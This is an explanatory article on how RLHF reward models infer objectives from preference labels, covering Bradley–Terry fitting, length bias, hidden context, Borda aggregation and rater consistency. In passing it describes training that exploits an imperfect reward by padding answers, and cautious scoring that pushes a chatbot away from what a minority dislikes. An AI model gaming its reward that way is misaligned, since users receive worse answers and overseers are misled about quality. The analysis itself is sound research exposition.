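# Inferring human objectives from preference data: what models of raters recover

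## What does it mean to infer an objective from preference labels?

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in part on comparisons between answers. A *rater*, who may be a person or another language model, reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The recorded choice is a *preference label*. Developers gather these labels because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, and because, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

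Developers assume that preference labels are evidence of an *objective*, a standard of good and bad that the labels should express, and they try to infer that standard from people's choices. Doing so requires a *rater model*, an account of how people get from a standard to a choice, including how reliable they are and whether they check the facts or go by appearances. Every method of learning from preference labels contains a rater model, even if its designers never mention it.

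### From labels to a trained model

Developers usually use preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start with a language model trained on a large body of text and then on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them. The model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and raters compare them. Many projects use a graded scale, such as five points with a tie in the middle, or the eight points without a tie that the AI company Anthropic used in its early work. Developers then commonly reduce the grade to a choice of one answer over the other, so "slightly better" and "far better" count the same. When several raters judge the same pair, a majority vote or some other rule combines their judgments. As Lambert points out, the winning answer may be incorrect, because it only has to beat an alternative that may also be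 wrong.

Next the developers fit a *reward function*, which gives each answer a number. In practice this is another language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. The last step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Since the reward function is only an estimate, pushing too hard on it can produce answers that score well and are bad. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point and maximise

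E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward function, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The classic case is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. According to Lambert, OpenAI trained it using about 10,000 example conversations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. Training now has more stages. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers reward correctness directly. Language models also supply many of the preference labels, though outsiders do not know what share they supply in the latest systems. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs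 without a separate reward function, but it relies on the same formula for how raters choose.

### The Bradley–Terry model

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It puts the chance that a rater picks the first of two answers at

P(first chosen) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first answer has a reward of 1.5 and the second 0.5, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) ≈ 0.73, the rater should pick the first answer about 73 times in 100. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

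Developers fit the formula to the labels they collected by looking for the reward function that makes those labels as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. They do this by minimising the average of −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all labelled pairs. With the rewards above, this term is 0.31 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the second, so less probable labels raise the average more. If 100 raters compared this one pair and 73 picked the first answer, the best-fitting difference in reward would be ln(73/27), or 0.99.

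This formula is already a fairly strong model of the rater. It assumes that only reward affects the rater's choice, apart from random noise that matters less as the gap between the answers grows. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which modern RLHF descends from, had people choose between one- or two-second video clips of an AI agent's behaviour. It treated reward as a hidden factor behind their choices and compared differences in reward to the differences in Elo points that predict the winner of a chess game. It also departed from the plain formula by assuming that people make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the better clip is.

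This correction to the rater model changes the inferred rewards even though the labels stay the same. If one label in ten is a coin flip, the chance of picking the first answer becomes 0.9 σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05, and the same 73 votes in 100 now imply a reward difference of 1.13 instead of the 0.99 from the plain formula.

### Predicting labels and recovering the objective

Developers can use a reward function fitted in this way to predict which answer a rater will choose on a new pair, or as a substitute for the true objective. *Predictive accuracy* is how well it predicts those choices, and *recovery* is how close it comes to the true objective. Developers can easily measure predictive accuracy by holding back some labels and comparing the predictions with them. They can't check recovery this way because they don't know the true objective.

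Training nonetheless requires recovering the objective. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers fit the reward function to comparisons but then use it to train an agent, and that this mismatch may lead to poor behaviour. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert calls a reward function's accuracy on test comparisons "a proxy for a proxy".

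A reward function can predict raters' choices perfectly and still lead to the wrong behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows this in a small constructed environment, with raters who make no errors and always prefer the stretch of behaviour with more total reward. A wrong reward function there reaches the lowest possible loss on an exhaustive set of their choices, yet the best course of action under it conflicts with the truly best one. This can happen wherever chance affects outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 3. An even gamble between the worst and the best is worth 1.5 on average, more than the sure middle outcome. If the best outcome were worth 1.5 instead of 3, flawless raters would choose between the outcomes exactly as before, because the order is the same, but the gamble would be worth only 0.75, less than the sure outcome.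 Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters' errors help, because how often people go against the ranking shows how large the differences in value are.

A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, under the stated assumptions. Reward functions often aren't identifiable. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity remains with several kinds of data, and when that ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever developers want to compute from R, such as the best behaviour. If R* is the true reward function, the data are enough to determine g(R*) when every R′ with f(R′) = f(R*) also has g(R′) = g(R*).

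Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt passes this test. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in reward, so no label can reveal the extra 10, but adding it also doesn't change the ranking of the answers or the outcome of training. Replacing the 3 with 1.5 in the gamble fails the test, because the best action depends on that change even though flawless raters' choices cannot reveal it.

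*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both this ambiguity and misspecification in inferring a reward function from behaviour. A model is *misspecified* if its assumptions rule out the process that produced the data. Suppose that raters respond to both the accuracy and the length of answers, but the fitted reward function can depend only on accuracy. No version of that function matches their choices, and with more data the fit settles on the closest available approximation, which may be some way from the objective. Held-out labels can reveal this kind of misfit, but not every kind.

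### Accuracy and length

Let a be the first answer's accuracy minus the second's, and l the first answer's length minus the second's, each on some fixed scale. A rater picks the first answer with probability σ(2a + l). Two models of the rater explain these choices equally well.

In the *value model*, the rater values both accuracy and length. The reward of an answer is twice its accuracy plus its length, and the rater chooses between answers based on that reward, as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. In the *shortcut model*, the rater values only accuracy, so the reward is twice the accuracy. The rater still leans towards the longer answer, perhaps because checking facts takes work and length looks like thoroughness. This lean adds the answer's length, l, to the rater's inclination to choose it but doesn't change its reward.

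Now take a pair in which the first answer is less accurate and longer, with a = −0.4 and l = 1.

| | Value model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in reward | 2(−0.4) + 1 = 0.2 | 2(−0.4) = −0.8 |
| Added by the shortcut | 0 | 1 |
| Chance of picking the first answer | σ(0.2) ≈ 55% | σ(−0.8 + 1) = σ(0.2) ≈ 55% |
| Better answer | the first | the second |

The two models make the same forecast for this pair and every other, whatever a and l are, so no number of further labels would favour either model. The weights of 2 on accuracy and 1 on length are identifiable from the labels, provided that accuracy and length do not always rise and fall together, but the labels cannot show how much of the weight on length belongs to the objective. In the models between these two, the rater values length with some weight w, and the remaining 1 − w is a shortcut. All of these models predict 55%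 for this pair, but the first answer is better only in those with w above 0.8.

Training magnifies the disagreement. Under the value model's reward function, a rewrite that makes an answer longer is an improvement as long as it loses less than half as much accuracy as it gains in length, and reinforcement learning will favor such rewrites. If the shortcut model is true, every such rewrite that loses any accuracy makes the answer worse. A developer who fits the plain Bradley–Terry model gets the value model's reward function by default, since the formula has no term for a shortcut. The fitted model may therefore be misspecified even if its predictions are perfect. The same problem arises with features other than length, because choices alone cannot separate what people want from their mistakes without some assumption about how people err.

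Something similar happens on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models using people's votes between answers from two anonymous models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry fit, so that each model's score would reflect its strength with style held constant. Length was the dominant style factor. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the day, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Leaving the length term out of the score amounts to adopting the shortcut model, which the voting data did not require. Li and colleagues grant that what counts as a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". They also warn that length may correlate with substance, since writing out a chain of reasoning can make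 an answer both longer and better.

Other corrections are easier to defend. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the site found that voters in one kind of session favoured the answer on the left, and added a term to absorb the effect. Presumably nobody values an answer for being on the left. The same update removed an advantage for models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation. That correction is a little less clear-cut, since a user might reasonably like a reply that continues in the same manner. Scale AI, which runs a similar ranking, lists loading time as a confounder alongside length and formatting in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extends Arena's controls to the emotional tone of answers and notes that a positive tone may itself go with better answers. In each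 case the statistics are routine, but the votes don't determine which effects to subtract.

### Whose standard the labels should express

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind settling such decisions by asking what raters really prefer: that each person has a preference between the two answers, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining the labels of people who disagree recovers a true signal. According to the paper, labels range from strong evidence of a stable preference to no evidence at all, when people respond without having a preference. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot distinguish raters who have no view from raters who find two answers equally good, because both groups will split evenly and the fitted difference in reward will be zero.

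Even a clear and stable preference may be irrelevant, depending on why the developers asked for it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play, and "recovering the objective" means something different in each.

In the role of *extension*, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they marked down applicants for the labelling work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Recovery succeeds here if the reward function ranks new answers as the designers would, which they can test by labelling a sample themselves. If the designers dislike padding, a rater's preference for long answers is an error, even if it is sincere.

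Raters can instead supply *evidence* about something that does not depend on the designers' opinion. It may be a fact, such as whether a model has stated the right dose of a medicine. Recovery then means that the reward function tracks the truth, which raters and designers may both get wrong, and a preference for long answers is a source of error. Or the evidence may concern what a community thinks, such as whether people find a phrase offensive. Coyne argues that the result should then be a proportion rather than a yes or no, because the spread of opinion is what the labels measure. That estimate should include a preference for long answers to the extent that the community shares it.

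The role of *authority* is the least familiar. The raters form a representative group, which Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", and their verdict gives the designers a reason to act because of who the raters are, whether or not it matches an independent standard. Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each rater separately and has the practitioner choose which people or groups decide, and in what proportion. Under this role, recovering the objective means extending the group's verdicts faithfully to new cases and combining them by a fair rule. If the group prefers longer responses, then length is part of the objective. The remaining errors are mostly slips, such as clicking the wrong button, and perhaps biases that the raters would disown if someone pointed them out.

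Developers do not always say which role they intend raters to play. Anthropic's early project let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as treating the raters as evidence. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the instructions did not specify whether to follow company policy, their own understanding of those words or the community's. Raters who apply different standards produce labels aimed at different objectives, and a single reward function fitted to all the labels may not recover any of those objectives.

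Coyne proposes collecting separate labels for separate qualities, with raters in the role that suits each one. For factual accuracy that role would usually be evidence, and for style it would be extension, since Coyne holds that the designers are entitled to decide their product's style. In the example of accuracy and length, people able to check the facts would judge a and the designers would say what length is worth, so nobody would have to infer both from the same preference label.

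## What does the standard preference model recover when its assumptions fail?

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to any collection of preference labels produces a reward function, even if the raters did not choose the way the model assumes. That function always has a precise meaning, but the meaning depends on which pairs of answers the raters compared and who the raters were, as well as what they wanted.

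### The closest available model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, make no assumption about raters and begin with the labels. Each label consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Let P(x, y, y′) be the frequency of labels in which a rater chose y over y′. The *conditional preference distribution* is then

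ω(y ≻ y′ | x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

This is the share of a pair's labels that went to y. Unlimited labels would determine this share exactly for every pair that raters compare, but nothing else about the pair.

A reward function can reproduce all the shares only if they factorise. There must be a positive function h with

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair in the data. The left side is the odds that a rater chooses y, and the condition requires those odds to be a ratio of two numbers, one belonging to each answer. The reward is then ln h. This ties the pairs together. If the labels favour A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, they have to favour A over C by 6 to 1, or 86%. If the actual figure is 70%, no reward function fits.

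The condition can fail even if every rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two raters who assign three answers rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4. If their labels are pooled equally, the odds for the third answer over the first are 11.0, but the formula requires 11.3. This gap hardly matters, but other mixtures of raters produce much larger ones.

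Developers can also make the condition hold by the way they assemble the pairs. Suppose they draw every chosen answer from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model, independently given the prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove that such data always fit a Bradley–Terry model, with reward ln(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)), where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the strong and weak models write y in response to prompt x. This reward measures how much likelier the strong model is to produce an answer, so if it uses bullet points more often than the weak model, answers with bullet points will tend to get higher reward. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the reward recovers human objectives. If developers make the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, the two answers are no longer independent, and the Bradley–Terry model may be misspecified.

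When the shares do not factorise, fitting finds the nearest set of shares that do. Pukdee and colleagues show that the average loss equals

C + Z · E[KL(ω ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))],

where C and Z do not depend on the reward function and the average E runs over pairs in proportion to how often raters compare them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence here is the extra loss per label from forecasting with the wrong probability. For a true share p and a forecast q it is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). If 60% of raters choose the first answer, a forecast of 50% costs only 0.02, while a forecast of 5% costs 1.14, so the fit works hardest to avoid confident mistakes. Mathematicians call this a *KL projection*: out of all Bradley–Terry models, maximum likelihood picks the one with the smallest average divergence from the labels.

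More data brings the fit closer to this projection but does not reduce the projection's own error. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of Bradley–Terry shares so that no reward function could reproduce them but their projection stayed the same. With 131,072 labels, the fitted rewards were about equally close to their target for both sets of shares. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original shares and 6.6 for the altered ones.

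### What the weighting means for data collection

If a Bradley–Terry model can represent how often raters choose each answer in a pair, the choice of pairs affects only how many labels developers need. Otherwise, it can also change the reward function they recover, even with the same raters. Fitting the model reduces errors on common pairs even when this increases errors on rare ones, and pairs that nobody compares have no effect on the fit. Developers who care about particular comparisons, such as those between two nearly equal answers to a medical question, therefore have to collect enough of them.

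Pukdee and colleagues also measure how well a dataset covers the comparisons on which developers will use the reward function. Their measure, *connectivity*, is high when any two candidate reward functions that disagree on the test answers also disagree on the training pairs, so the labels can distinguish them. They fitted reward functions to 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Training on two safety datasets, which had low connectivity to the test, gave 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. Training on SHP, which had the highest connectivity, gave 78.4%. UltraFeedback's own training pairs gave 82.2%, with less connectivity than SHP but larger gaps in reward between answers. Four datasets are little evidence for a general rule. Another reward model also supplied the test labels, so the percentages measure agreement with that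 model.

### Pooled raters

According to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, pooled labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula if each answer has one fixed reward, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases for two answers follows a standard logistic distribution. Groups with opposite tastes do not meet these conditions. Sun and colleagues also argue that training can tolerate distorted rewards as long as the answers are in the right order. However, the size of the rewards affects how far training shifts a model, and pooling raters can change even the order.

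In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the problem *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences a label but that the reward function isn't given. The obvious example is the rater's identity, but hidden context also includes the instructions a rater received, the day of the week, and passing lapses of judgment. Because the reward function takes only the prompt and the answer as input, it must somehow average over everything else.

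They prove that it does so by a voting rule, the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. If raters compare all pairs equally often and the reward function is free to give each answer any number, the fitted rewards rank the answers exactly by their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof and trace its central equation to work by Ernst Zermelo on tournaments in 1929. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

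the sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = the sum over z of ω(y ≻ z)

for every answer y. The wins that the model predicts for y match the wins that y actually has. Since the left side rises with r(y), an answer with more wins must have a higher reward.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A > B > C, 40% rank them B > C > A, and nobody makes mistakes. If raters compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the labels and gets the higher reward. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A still wins 60% against B and also wins 60% against C, so its average win rate is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C averages 20%. The standard model fitted to these labels gives B a reward 0.31 above A's, and A a reward 1.24 above C's.

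| Pair | Share of labels | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model's predictions are off by 18 points on every pair, and on the first pair it predicts the wrong winner. Adding an answer that every rater thinks is worse than B reversed the model's ranking of A and B, even though no rater changed their mind about those two.

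Whether this is a failure depends on what the labels are for. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head, as A does here. Anyone who thinks a majority should prevail will object. But B is nobody's last choice, and as Halpern and colleagues note, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that split opinion. Its critics complain that this rewards blandness. If raters have the role that Coyne calls authority, either rule might be defensible, but the designers ought to choose between them knowingly. Many make the choice by accident when they take a majority vote on each pair before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, this step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win. In the example,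 the Copeland rule puts A first.

The ranking also depends on the mix of comparisons. If A against B makes up more than half of them, with the rest split evenly between the other two pairs, A comes out ahead. Adding three paraphrases of B to the pool, again with all pairs compared equally often, also makes A overtake B, because comparisons with C now count for less. This matters in practice because language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings, and the number of wordings has little to do with what raters value. One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of closeness.

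Shirali and colleagues looked for this sensitivity in surveys by the Pew Research Center. They estimated how much groups of respondents valued each option and then computed Borda rankings under different mixes of comparisons. A different mix could change the ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions and the top option in 136. In half of the questions where the ranking changed, moving 23% or less of the sampling probability was enough to change it. The options are survey answers, and their estimated values depend on an assumed choice model, so the figures do not carry over directly to chatbot answers. But they suggest that real opinions can produce such reversals.

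Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60% in the example falsely place C above B, B's win rate falls to 40% and A wins.

In real training each answer usually appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues observe, and a single network has to score all the answers, so the Borda result holds at best approximately. Restricting the form of the reward function can also add errors. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when rewards are a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers the first.

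### Strength of preference

A developer might instead want the answer with the highest average benefit. Suppose that 60% of raters gain 1 from seeing A rather than B, while 40% gain 10 from seeing B rather than A. The average gain from choosing B over A is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. But if each rater picks the answer they like better, 60% of the labels favor A. The fitted model then gives A the higher reward, because the labels show which answer each rater prefers but not by how much.

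Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US subsidy for poorer students. Their labels train the chatbot to leave it out, which benefits them slightly but greatly harms the students who need the money.

Suppose 60% of raters gain 1 from A and 40% gain 10 from B, so B is better on average. If both groups followed the Bradley–Terry formula, their errors would help the model rank B higher. The majority would choose A only 73% of the time, since they gain little from it, and B would win 56% of all labels. But the formula's choice probabilities level off for large differences. If the majority gained 3 instead of 1, A would win 57% of the labels even though B would still be better on average by 2.2.

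In general, no method can use such labels to rank answers by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two answers and two equal groups of error-free raters. The first answer is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, the second answer is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In another, it is worth 1 and −3, an average of −1. Both populations split their labels evenly, so any method must rank the answers the same way for both, and that ranking is wrong for one of them. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters who make errors of any continuous kind. In one proof, they multiply all rewards by a factor such as 100 and assign them to only 1% of the raters, leaving everyone else indifferent. The average benefit stays the same, but nearly all the labels become equally likely to favor either answer.

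The Borda ranking and the ranking by average benefit agree if the hidden context shifts the value of every answer by independent random amounts from the same well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but it doesn't hold when disagreement affects some answers much more than others, as with the Pell Grant.

### Distributional preference learning

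Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context. *Distributional preference learning* gives each answer a whole distribution of rewards instead of a single number. In one version that distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(first chosen) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced rewards. Developers fit either one by maximum likelihood, as before. An answer that wins about half of its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike will get a wide distribution. For a whole dataset, the measure r² gives the share of the variation in reward that the answers themselves explain, and a low value points to hidden context.

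They tested the method on Anthropic's early comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the original data, the prompt indicated which standard applied, because the raters judging harmlessness mostly saw prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They fitted reward functions based on Llama-2-7B and checked how often each one scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

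| Reward function | Labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-value | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the mixture, since r² was lower for the combined labels than for either set alone. In the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two together. In the ten-value version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions give such different values for the same labels, r² is useful for comparing datasets within a version but means little as an absolute number.

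With the distributions alone, both versions preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The safety improvement in the cautious rows came from scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers on which the two standards conflict. This lowered accuracy on helpfulness to about two points below the standard model's. Such caution makes sense when the conflict is over safety. If raters differed only in taste, it would push a chatbot away from anything that a minority disliked.

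### Why it matters who gave each label

A wide distribution could mean that raters disagree with one another or that each of them wavers, and anonymous labels are not enough to distinguish the two. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator can consistently estimate how much the difference in reward between two answers varies across raters without some information about who gave each label. An M-estimator is any method that minimises a sum of losses, one for each label. Maximum likelihood and most machine learning methods are M-estimators. A consistent estimate converges on the truth as labels accumulate.

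With unlimited anonymous labels, the sum that an M-estimator optimises depends on the raters only through their average probability of choosing each answer. For example, one population might be indifferent between two answers, while in another half the raters favour the first by 2 and half favour the second by 2. Both populations choose the first answer 50% of the time, so every M-estimator converges on the same variance estimate for both, although the true variance is 0 in one and 4 in the other. Distributional preference learning is also an M-estimator, and it can return a spread only because it assumes a shape for the distribution and treats the rewards of the two answers as independent.

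Linking just two labels to the same rater is enough to distinguish the two camps from indifferent raters. Let J₁ be the chance that a random rater, judging the pair twice, picks the first answer both times, and J₂ the chance of picking the first answer and then the second. The variance across raters in the probability of choosing the first answer is J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)². With indifferent raters, J₁ is 0.25 and the variance is 0. With the two camps, J₁ is 0.395 and the variance is 0.145. A model trained on linked labels from different prompts can predict J₁ and J₂, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice. To convert the result into a variance of rewards, Shirali and colleagues divide by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average difference in reward. This approximation gives 0 for the indifferent raters and 2.3 for the camps, whose true variance is 4.

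Researchers can recover more when the data record which rater gave each label. Latent class models aim to identify the mixture of rater types in a population, and Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to do this under mild structural conditions. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward function fitted to anonymous labels agreed with the average reward of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs, while a reward function fitted only to labels on which all three types agreed reached 93.9%. Because the second method discards every disagreement, Shirali and colleagues suggest that fitting a separate reward function for each type and averaging the results may be more practical.

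Knowing which rater made each choice still does not put different raters' gains on a common scale. A rater who consistently chooses one answer over another may care a great deal about the difference or may make few errors, and averaging rewards across raters requires an assumption about which is true.

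## How do raters arrive at their labels?

Rater models are meant to describe how people judge answers, but the cognitive and social side of those judgments remains "strikingly under-examined", according to Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the existing measurements come from small studies, and some don't fully support their headline claims.

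### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about. The political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found that on several issues the earlier answers barely predicted the later ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to preference data and distinguishes four kinds of response.

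A *non-attitude* comes from a rater who has no preference and answers only to complete the task. A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change the answer. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or in how the rater does it, such as misunderstanding the scale. A *genuine preference* reflects the rater's values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled.

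Ghafouri and colleagues propose distinguishing genuine preferences from non-attitudes, constructed preferences and artifacts by asking raters the same question twice under different conditions. Repeating an item later should reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it without changing its meaning should reveal constructed preferences. Reversing the order of two answers detects one kind of artifact, where raters choose an answer because of its position. Genuine preferences should stay the same across these tests and also fit the rater's related views and behaviour. On a 100-point scale, a rater's consistency is the share of repeated items whose two scores differ by no more than a threshold, such as 15 points.

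Retests miss raters who consistently read the question in an unintended way, because their answers stay the same. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Finding these raters requires interviews, or a statistical check for items that groups answer differently even when their members have the same underlying view.

### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

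In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one rater gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, including one in which a rater gave a friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, including scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater could see as balanced or evasive. They classed four as artifacts and only one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

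The researchers sorted the 44 cases, which had all failed the same test, by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable view about such content. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but this follows almost directly from their criterion. The sample also contains only inconsistent ratings, so it cannot show how common non-attitudes are. In a broader count, scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items, but only 65 of those 136 pairs involved identical answers. In the rest, the rater may have had a good reason to give different scores.

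The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. Raters scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of those decisions are debatable. For example, in a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, only one prompt included "without exploiting them".

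The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. This analysis defines inconsistency differently. Language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, and each theme with at least five prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of scores drawn at random from all of that rater's scores.

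They averaged this ratio over themes and split the raters at the median, so filtering removes about half of them. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

They counted the flips by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its harm score was above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters, rather than from everyone, changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from.

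More seriously, the definition can treat raters who respond consistently to severity as having weak or absent preferences. Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Suppose that within every theme a rater gives 10 to the mild prompts, 50 to the doubtful ones and 90 to the severe ones. The ratio of within-theme to overall variation is then about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about child safety and 10 to every prompt about finance has a ratio of 0, despite ignoring what each prompt asks for. The results show that harm labels depend on who does the rating, but they don't show that the excluded raters lacked preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward function.

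### When preferences are stable

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. An earlier experiment supports this. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) sometimes replaced one of two answers with an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored the replacement lower more than 97% of the time.

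Raters' choices are less stable when it is less obvious which answer is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, with one answer in each pair written with access to personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". This gap would be expected if clear differences produce stable preferences, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

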